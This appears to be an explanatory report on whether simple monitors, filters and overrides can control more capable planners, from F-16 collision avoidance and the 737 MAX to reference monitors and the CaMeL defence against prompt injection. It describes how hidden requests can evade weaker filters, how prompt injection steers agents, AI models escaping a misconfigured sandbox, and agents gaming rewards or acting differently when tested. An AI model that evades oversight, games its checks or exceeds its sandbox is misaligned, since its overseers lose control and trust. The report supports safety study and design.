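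Suppose a bank's program makes a transfer by taking £100 from one account and then adding £100 to another, and the rule is that no run may end with the money taken but not added. This rule is not a safety property, because a run that stops after the first step breaks it, but a run that continues to the second step obeys it. A halting monitor would have to block every transfer, since the program could crash between the two steps. An editing monitor withholds the first step until the program attempts the second, then carries out both. If the program never attempts the second step, no money leaves the account. Computer scientists have proved that editing monitors can enforce every safety property and some other rules.

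Withholding an action works only if the program can continue without the result and the action can be delayed. A one-second delay is acceptable for a bank transfer but often not for a steering command. A monitor could enforce "eventually deliver" by inserting the actions that make the delivery, but it would then need the goods, a van and the customer's address, and therefore much of the ability of the seller it supervises. Editing does not reveal what the clinic's system would have answered in another case, either. The monitor could replace every answer with the same sentence, but that again enforces a stricter rule and makes the system useless for booking.

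### Predicting what a program will do

A more ambitious approach is to inspect the planner's code in advance and decide whether it will ever do harm. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, show informally why no checker can do this for every program. Suppose someone claims to have such a checker. An opponent can write a program that runs a copy of the checker on the program's own code, then does harm if the verdict is "safe" and behaves well if it is "harmful". The checker must therefore be wrong about this program or never give an answer.

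More generally, *Rice's theorem* (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) notes that the theorem covers what a program does, not how its text looks. A computer can easily check whether a program is shorter than 100 lines, but it cannot check in every case that a program will never delete a patient's record.

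Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They start from the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this question in every case. They then imagine a program that runs some other program T and then harms people. The harm occurs if and only if T finishes, so a perfect harm-checker would also solve the halting problem. Finally, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

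In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge argues that Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must handle arbitrary programs, while engineers need to check only the program they have built, and can build it to be easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER also questions the assumption about superintelligence, because a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but in practice people carry out the ones they have reason to.

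Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they doubt that a machine restricted in this way could still help with epidemics or poverty. They also concede that approximate checking is possible, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. This conclusion is much milder than their title suggests, although a capable planner may look for the cases the checker gets wrong.

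CSER has the stronger logical argument, but its reply mainly helps people who design a program to be checkable, and nobody writes a large neural network line by line. For such networks, the obstacle is often size rather than undecidability. A single pass through an ordinary network always finishes, so a computer could in principle test every input. Melo and colleagues calculate that this takes 2^L tests for an input of L bits. At 300 bits, about 37 characters of plain text, that is more tests than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no verifier of highly expressive systems can be infallible, complete and fast at once. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds a limit that extra computing power does not remove. Any sound verification system with fixed rules can describe only a limited amount of information, and some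 individual cases contain more.

A shield avoids most of these difficulties because it checks actions against a finite model and does not predict the planner. This difference matters more when the planner can change its own code. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a currently safe system will still be safe after its next such change. Anyone who certifies the planner may therefore have to recertify it after each change, but a shield doesn't depend on that certification.

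This advantage disappears when the proposed action is to run a program. AI agents routinely write code and ask to run it, and Rice's theorem again limits a gate that has to determine what the code will do.

### Refusing whatever the checker cannot verify

A guardrail can still be safe if it is allowed to block harmless programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a guardrail that decides which programs may run on a computer. The guardrail is *sound* if it blocks every dangerous program and *complete* if it blocks only dangerous ones. No algorithm can be both for any non-trivial kind of dangerous behaviour. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment to require both, since their control strategy must stop harmful actions and allow all others.

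A guardrail can be sound if it doesn't also have to be complete. A guardrail that blocks everything is sound, and so is one that runs only a short list of programs that someone has proved safe. A finite blacklist is never sound, because there are infinitely many ways to write a program with the same dangerous behaviour.

Refusing too much can never break a safety property, as Schneider observes, so a monitor that errs in that direction only makes the planner less useful. Suppose a planner proposes 1,000 programs, of which 10 are dangerous, and the checker can prove that 600 of the 990 harmless ones are safe. It refuses the other 400. Nothing dangerous runs, but the planner loses 390 harmless programs, or 39 percent of its useful work. A more capable planner might lose more, because longer and more unusual programs are harder for a fixed checker to verify. It might lose less if it learns to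 write programs that the checker can verify.

Melo and colleagues add a judge function that examines every output of the model. If it rejects one, the system gives a pre-approved substitute instead. This works for any model that always finishes. An AI agent that runs in a loop may not, so they suggest limiting the number of steps. The method makes the system slower and may make it less accurate, because the substitute is often not the best answer. It also needs an acceptable substitute for every situation, and "do nothing" is not acceptable for a machine that is keeping a patient alive. Melo and colleagues regard writing the judge function as the main practical difficulty.

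The checker can also require a proof that the program obeys the rule. In *proof-carrying code*, a method from 1997, the programmer does the difficult work of finding this proof and supplies it with the program. The recipient's computer only has to check the proof before running the program. Schneider notes that such a program needs no monitor while it runs.

### A small checker and a much stronger prover

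Mathematicians use the same division of labour in proof assistants such as Lean. A user writes a theorem in Lean's formal language, and a person or a program constructs a proof in which every step follows from fixed logical rules. A small program called the *kernel* checks the proof but does not search for one. Its verdict does not depend on who or what produced the proof. The software that helps find proofs does not have to be reliable, because a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it. Programmers have also written independent kernels, so people can check the same proof with more than one.

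In the autumn of 2026, the gap between prover and checker became very large. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). It implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

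Lean's kernel could not have found either proof, but it can reject a false step in both. This is the best case for a simple substrate, because even a stronger prover cannot make an invalid step valid. But the circumstances are unusually favourable. Logic has an exact rule for which steps are valid, the kernel receives the whole proof, and the only consequence of a rejection is that the prover has to try again.

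*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) discusses the assumptions behind trusting a checker that accepts a proof that a computer system is safe. Such a proof is the only way to be sure, because safety is a claim about everything the system will ever do, and no finite number of tests can cover that. But the proof guarantees safety only if, among other conditions, the checker accepts only genuine proofs and the underlying theory contains no contradiction. The proof itself establishes none of these conditions. A mistake in the checker's code would violate the first even if the theory were perfect. The risk is probably small for a kernel that many people have examined, although a prover that searches for mistakes would test it harder than ordinary use does.

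The larger risk is that the formal statement does not mean what people intended. To show that a problem is NP-hard, mathematicians translate other problems into it, and the translation has to be fast. If the formal definition left out the word "fast", the translation could solve the original problem, however long that took, and then output an easy example with the same answer. The theorem would become nearly trivial, and the kernel would still accept the proof. Small conventions can also change a statement's meaning. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 and division by zero as 0. A prover that only has to satisfy the kernel could exploit either convention, by design or by accident.

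People therefore have to read the statement and its definitions. They must also check the assumptions that Lean records for each theorem, since an author can assume a step instead of proving it. This is far less work than reading the proof. Mathematicians have agreed on what matrix multiplication means for well over a century, but nobody has a comparable definition of "this plan will not harm anyone". Someone would have to write that definition before a kernel could check a proof of the sentence, and the guarantee would be no better than the definition.

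### Filters with less computing power than the model

A prover has to give the kernel its evidence, but companies that run large language models often use filters that receive only text, with no proof that it is harmless. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that some models can defeat any such filter that has much less computing power than they do.

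Their main theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough to be unpredictable. For any such source, there is a language model and a way of generating adversarial prompts that can make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from the innocent ones. Such a filter must block both kinds at nearly the same rate, so if it accepts 99 percent of innocent prompts, it must also accept about 99 percent of the adversarial ones.

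The proof works by hiding a harmful request in an ordinary-looking prompt, so that recovering the request takes a moderate amount of computation that the model can do but the filter cannot. The theorem assumes that *time-lock puzzles* exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it without a long calculation, even with many computers working in parallel. The theorem also assumes that *one-way functions* exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers widely rely on them, but nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem.

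The theorem applies to some models, not all. Ball and colleagues construct a model with a special mode that recovers hidden requests and obeys them. They acknowledge that this may seem contrived, but argue that a filter imposed from outside, for example by a regulator, has to work whatever the model's internals are, so a single counterexample rules out a universal guarantee. That is correct, but it does not show that any particular model in use is impossible to filter. Rice's theorem is limited in the same way, because it rules out a method that works for every program but does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

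An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), includes variants in which a stronger filter does not help. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, the existence of one-way functions is enough to defeat every efficient (polynomial-time) filter. If the model instead publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, the existence of public-key encryption is enough. These variants use weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

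A second theorem concerns filters that examine the model's answers. For any model, there are a second model of similar speed and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's ordinary ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. However, neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm, which may take far longer to compute than either has time for. The measure represents damage that appears only later, such as the harm from a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues point out that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise.

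They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and in the earlier version they argue that an AI's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. This is persuasive for harms that take intelligence to recognise. It does not apply to a lorry's speed limiter, because a speed of 100 km/h cannot be disguised as 80. A designer can also restrict what passes through the filter. The first theorem requires varied prompts, and if a chatbot accepts only ten fixed requests, no other request can be hidden in them, though this makes the chatbot much less useful. The remaining option is to give the filter as much computing power as the model, but then someone has to make sure that the filter itself is safe.

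### Does a regulator need as much variety as the system it regulates?

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety". People sometimes cite this law to argue that a simple controller can never govern a complex system. If the law applied to every kind of control, a two-state monitor could not constrain a capable planner.

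Ashby's law is a theorem about counting. Suppose a regulator faces D possible disturbances and has R possible responses, and each combination leads to some outcome. Suppose also that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then, however well the regulator chooses,

number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

For example, suppose the temperature outdoors takes one of nine values, from 0 to 8 °C, and a heater has three settings, which make the room 12, 15 or 18 degrees warmer than outdoors. The best strategy is to use the highest setting when it is 0 to 2 °C outside, the middle one at 3 to 5 °C and the lowest at 6 to 8 °C, which keeps the room at 18, 19 or 20 °C. With nine disturbances and three responses, no strategy can leave fewer than three possible outcomes. Keeping the room at exactly 18 °C would take nine settings.

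The supposition about single responses is essential, and stopping does not satisfy it. A factory press can have a light beam in front of it that stops the machine when a hand breaks it. A hand might be there for a thousand reasons, but the outcome is always a stopped press, so one response handles all thousand disturbances. The rule is also less strict than the heater's. Instead of one exact outcome, it requires only that the press never close on a hand, which a great many outcomes satisfy.

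A regulator needs many responses when it has to hit a target and each disturbance pushes the system somewhere different. One response is enough if it leads to an acceptable outcome from every state where the regulator might need it. This is close to the difference between liveness and safety. Halting a program stops it from sending messages, but also from making deliveries, and a monitor responsible for the deliveries would need a remedy for each thing that could prevent them.

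Ashby's inequality counts the available responses but not the computation needed to decide when to use each one. The light beam makes that decision easy. A prompt filter also has only two responses, accept and reject, but Ball and colleagues show that choosing correctly between them can take as much computation as running the model. A simple monitor can therefore have every response it needs and still fail because it cannot detect the danger.

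Stopping also has to be possible and safe. The press can stop within a fraction of a second at any point in its cycle. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so a system that overrides its pilot needs another manoeuvre that is safe from wherever the aircraft is.

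## How have simple overriding systems fared with pilots and AI agents?

Many of the systems that can override a pilot follow the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a simple, trusted controller with a complex one. According to Crenshaw (2008), this keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one. In the Boeing 777, for example, new and sophisticated software normally controls the flight, and a second controller based on the older 747's serves as the backup.

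### How the Simplex architecture works

The complex controller can be a neural network, a large program or a human pilot. Engineers verify the switch and usually the simple backup controller, but not the complex one. Hobbs and colleagues describe a version in which a monitor tests each command, much as a predictive safety filter does. The monitor predicts where the machine will be at the next test and checks whether the backup controller could still keep it safe from there. If not, the switch hands control to the backup.

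Suppose a drone is flying at 20 m/s towards a boundary it must not cross. The backup controller needs 40 metres to stop it, and the monitor runs every half-second, during which the drone covers 10 metres. At 60 metres from the boundary, the monitor lets the drone fly on, because it will still have 50 metres at the next check. At 50 metres, flying on would leave exactly the 40 metres needed to stop. If the engineers have added a 5-metre buffer, the backup controller takes over at 50 metres and the drone stops 10 metres short of the boundary. A monitor that checked only whether the drone could stop from its present position could approve a command at 41 metres, and half a second later the drone would be at 31 metres and unable to stop in time.

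The engineers also have to choose when to return control to the complex controller. If they return it as soon as the danger has passed, a complex controller that is still heading for the boundary will trigger the backup again, and the machine may jerk as control switches back and forth. Hobbs and colleagues say this could wear the actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. A latched switch instead leaves the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a human operator's approval.

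### Pulling fighter jets away from the ground

Flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths (Weber, 2024, *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*). Pilots do this when they pass out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. Engineers tried six warning systems on the F-16, but Air Force Magazine reports that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond, and conscious pilots got so many premature warnings that they ignored them or switched the systems off.

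In September 2014, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It is a Simplex system with the pilot as the complex controller. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. In flight, the software finds the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation, scans the map ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It also continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. When that path, with a safety buffer, touches the profile, the software takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

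The software has only this one manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a fixed recovery is easier to verify in advance than one optimised for each emergency, and pilots trust it more because it matches their training.

To decide how late Auto GCAS should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground at many angles and speeds, and to start a recovery when they were no longer comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. They counted any automatic recovery that began with less time left than this as free of nuisance, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Air Force Magazine gives the system's actual margin as between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds. For an aircraft descending at 100 m/s, that margin is 25 to 80 metres of height, compared with 150 metres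 for the 1.5-second limit.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### Why avoiding collisions comes third

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* lists the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) likewise ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions if pilots have switched it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false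 fly-up, in which the aircraft climbs away from a danger that isn't there, would probably make pilots turn the system off.

"Do no harm" also means the system stays inactive in many situations. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling or landing, at very low speed, or when a component it depends on has failed. Without that last rule, a faulty navigation unit could make the software roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers accepted that the pilot loses protection in these cases.

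Pilots can interrupt a recovery, choose a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch was an important reason pilots trusted the system. Pilots can also add to a recovery by pulling harder. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g instead of 5 and recovered about 1,300 feet higher than the software would have alone.

A second automatic system can conflict with the first. For example, a pull-up that avoids a hill may lead into another aircraft. The US Air Force Research Laboratory therefore gave its separate system for avoiding mid-air collisions nine manoeuvres to choose from, and then worked on combining the two systems. Another design keeps the monitors separate and responds to the most urgent danger first. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it may fly into forbidden airspace to avoid the ground, which is usually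 the right choice but still breaks a rule.

### How many pilots has it saved?

Lockheed Martin's undated page *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count, with 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by the system since late 2014. Shapiro counted four saves by May 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, written before the summer of 2022, gives 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest save in July 2020. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. These figures probably differ mainly because they date from different times, and the total by December 2026 may be higher.

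Counting saves also takes some judgment, because someone has to decide whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22, which has a simpler version of the system that uses a fixed minimum altitude. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin accepted only one. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded an alert, and the disoriented pilot recovered the aircraft himself.

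More air forces and aircraft are getting such systems. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers. On 2 December 2026, the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported a contract to equip Israel's F-16s with a system that takes control before a crash, even if the pilot is unconscious.

In testing, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and representative of real emergencies, the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 560. Auto GCAS only has to work when the pilot has already failed, so it can be useful even with a failure rate that would be far too high for a system needed on every flight. If a pilot headed for the ground on one flight in 100,000 and the system then failed one time in 560, both failures would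 occur together on one flight in 56 million.

This multiplication is valid only if the pilot's mistakes are independent of the system's weaknesses. F-16 pilots want to survive, and the ones who needed saving were unconscious, disoriented or distracted. None was looking for a dive that the software handles badly, and a pilot who wanted to crash could have turned the software off. The saves are strong evidence that a simple override can correct a more capable planner's accidental errors, but they provide almost no evidence about a planner that works against the override.

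### MCAS and the faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX is a case where the planner, here the pilot, was right and the override was wrong. Its engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too large during manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

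The 737 MAX has two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight. There was also no limit on how many times MCAS could activate. After the pilots corrected the stabiliser with the switches on their control columns, MCAS waited five seconds, then pushed the nose down again if the sensor still read high. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about half its available travel in that direction. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from moving the nose down, but Boeing designed MCAS to bypass that cut-off.

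On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the captain countered it more than 20 times. After he handed over to the first officer, the corrections became too small, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The day before, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser by cutting power to its motor.

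Pilots learned about MCAS after that crash, but this did not prevent the next one. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also had a false sensor reading, and they cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air made the stabiliser extremely hard to move by hand. The power came back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

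MCAS compared a few readings with fixed thresholds, so it was far simpler than the pilots' understanding of the situation. The pilots could see that the nose was dropping, but MCAS kept acting on one wrong reading and had enough control over the aircraft to overpower them. Designers want an override to have that much control when the planner is at fault, but it also lets the override defeat a planner that is correct.

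The US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft fly again in November 2020 after Boeing changed the software. The new version compares both sensors and shuts MCAS off if they disagree significantly. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the column. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is right, so switching off is the only sensible response. With three sensors, MCAS could rely on the two that agree and keep working if one were faulty.

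All these changes give authority back to the pilots, as the off switch on Auto GCAS does. This is reasonable when the pilot is trustworthy and the software may be wrong. A designer who distrusts the planner can't give it an off switch, so either the sensors and the override have to be much more reliable, or someone other than the planner has to control the switch.

### Pilots who tried to break the limits

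In September 2024, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (*Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026) tested a safety filter that could override the pilot of the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test autonomous flight. Over five flights, they asked the pilot to try to exceed the filter's limits on altitude, position and g-force.

Their filter blends two commands instead of switching between them:

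command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup is a level 180-degree turn. The software simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest safety margin, h, during the turn. It then sets the backup's share of control to λ = e^(−βh), where β is a constant chosen by the engineers. If β is 1, the backup gets about 5 percent of the control at a margin of 3, 37 percent at a margin of 1, and all of it at zero. The pilot therefore feels resistance build gradually as the aircraft nears the limit.

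Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. In another, he repeatedly steered towards forbidden airspace, and the filter kept the aircraft flying alongside it. In a third, he tried to breach the airspace boundary and the altitude floor at the same time, then pulled up hard. The filter let the aircraft climb but capped the commanded force at 4 g.

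The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter capped the command correctly, but the aircraft overshot because its control system is more complicated than the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft also bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The researchers could have reduced this by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to.

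These flights come closer than the Auto GCAS record to testing a planner that opposes its constraint. The pilot was far more capable than the filter, and he tried to break its limits but could not. However, he used only the controls in front of him and did not feed the filter false positions or alter its software. In one test, he ended the run by taking over from the filter. There were also only fourteen short tests, so many possible attacks were not tried.

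The pilot in these tests was human, although Singletary and colleagues designed the filter for AI pilots too. The US defence research agency DARPA announced in April 2024 that machine-learning agents had flown the same aircraft, the X-62A, in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. Safety pilots on board could have switched the AI off, but never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging about the agents, but it doesn't show that the override works. Singletary and colleagues also cite earlier work in which runtime assurance supervised a neural network that steered an aircraft along a taxiway.

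### Reference monitors

Computer security has always had to assume that someone is working against the system. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. Anderson gave it three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof.
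- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An operating system's file permissions work roughly like this. A program can't read the disk directly and must send a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which checks whether the user may open the file. If the program could edit the list of permissions, the check would not be tamper-proof. If it could reach the disk another way, the system would not always invoke the check. Either way, the program would get the file even though the check itself contained no mistake.

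The third requirement is the reason for keeping the monitor simple. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that a kernel of about 8,700 lines of code meets its specification. The proof took around 20 person-years, including time spent developing reusable tools. The kernels of popular operating systems have millions of lines, and nobody has completely verified one.

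### Putting an AI agent behind an interpreter

An AI agent that reads email and web pages while acting for a user is vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in that text. For example, an attacker might add a line to a meeting note telling the agent to send the user's files to a stranger. Language models have no firm boundary between data and instructions, so the agent may follow the attacker's instructions.

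One defence is to train another model to detect such text. In AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024), a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks for testing agents, attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25 percent of cases, and a detector reduced this to 8 percent. But detectors do much worse when attackers adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of these, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12.

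Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues took the reference monitor's approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, puts a fixed program between the language model and its tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document that he requested in the last meeting:

1. One model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program. It says to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it.
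2. A fixed interpreter runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the notes, a second model reads them and returns the address and the name. This model can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before it sends the document, it checks these labels against security rules written in ordinary code. If the rules don't allow the action, it stops or asks the user.

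An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received the notes. An attacker could still replace Bob's address with another one. But the label shows that the address came from the notes, so the rules can block the message if the recipient has no right to read the document.

CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an agent with no defence. It also needed nearly three times as much model input and output. The security guarantee covers only the flows of data and control that the rules address. An attacker can still make the agent give a false summary of a document, and Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that some information can leak indirectly, for example through the number of times a program repeats a step.

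Performance falls further when the agent's steps are hard to plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) adapted the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, where the next click often depends on what appears. The planner writes the whole plan, with all its branches, before it sees any untrusted content. The system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of the best unprotected models. Hidden instructions could not add new actions, but an attacker who changed what was on the screen could still steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

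CaMeL protects a well-meaning planner from outsiders. It relies on the first model to write a program that does what the user asked. If that model had aims of its own, it could write a harmful program, and the security rules would be the only obstacle. The interpreter would still check each action against those rules, but they would have to cover everything a hostile planner might try with the permitted tools, which is much harder than keeping a document from a stranger.

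Asking the user for approval has the same weakness as the F-16's early warnings, because people who get too many requests stop reading them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, addressed this by running its coding agent in a *sandbox*, an environment with fixed limits on the files and network addresses it can reach. The agent needs no approval to act within these limits. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that this had cut permission requests by 84 percent in its internal use.

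A misconfigured sandbox may not contain a model at all. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The barrier that the testers were relying on was missing, so the models did not have to defeat one to get out. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

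## Where do learned policies exploit gaps in fixed rules and rewards?

A planner can score well on a fixed rule as written while defeating the rule's purpose. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, or often *reward hacking* when the rule is a reward function. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove in circles to hit them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

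### Why searching finds the gaps

Suppose a reward function scores 99.9 percent of plans correctly but rates the other 0.1 percent, which are useless, far above the rest. A planner that compares 10 random plans has a 1 percent chance of finding an overrated one. One that compares 1,000 has a 63 percent chance, and one that compares 10,000 is almost certain to find one. Each planner picks the plan with the highest score, so it chooses an overrated plan whenever it finds one, whether or not it can detect the scoring error. The reward function is equally accurate in all three cases, but the planner that compares 10,000 plans nearly always chooses a useless one.

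Hard limits have a related problem, because a planner that gains by approaching a limit will spend much of its time at the edge. Imagine a lorry limiter that reads 2 km/h too low, so it allows 92 km/h instead of 90. A driver who cruises at 80 is never affected by the error, but a driver in a hurry keeps the pedal down and breaks the limit on every clear stretch of motorway. An engineer who tested the limiter with the first driver would badly underestimate how often the second breaks the limit. The usual remedy is a safety margin larger than the biggest likely error, but that margin slows the hurried driver all day.

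Forbidding bad plans one at a time has another weakness, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. Suppose a shop rewards an AI agent for its average customer rating. The agent's best plan is to give vouchers to anyone who leaves five stars, which would bring the average to 4.9. The shop bans vouchers, so the agent offers free delivery for five stars instead and gets 4.8. The shop then bans all gifts, so the agent asks only satisfied customers for a rating and gets 4.7. Each of these bans lowers the average by only 0.1. Better service would get 4.2, so the agent will choose it only after the shop has banned every trick that scores higher. The next trick tends to resemble the last one because similar plans usually score well for the same reason.

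This argument is strongest when the rule lists forbidden methods. A rule about outcomes can block many methods at once. The cart's shield, for example, excludes every state from which a crash might become unavoidable, so it doesn't need to list ways of driving into the wall. This works only because "crash" has an exact definition and the model covers every way to reach one, whereas the shop has no comparable definition of a dishonest rating.

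Specification gaming does not require foresight. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects cases in which simulated evolution surprised the people running it. In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when given inputs peculiar to the test environment.

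Ofria then gave the test environment the same kind of random inputs as the main one. Copying speeds levelled off, then began to rise again. This time the programs used the random inputs to decide whether to perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them were slow during the test and fast afterwards. This trick was a close variant of the first, and both worked because Ofria measured copying speed in the test environment but wanted to control it in the main one. He finally solved the problem by tracking speed in the main environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

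The same difficulty can arise when training language models. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can leave undetected ones in place. They instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a particular set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented hacks the monitors had missed.

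### What a fixed objective does to the things it omits

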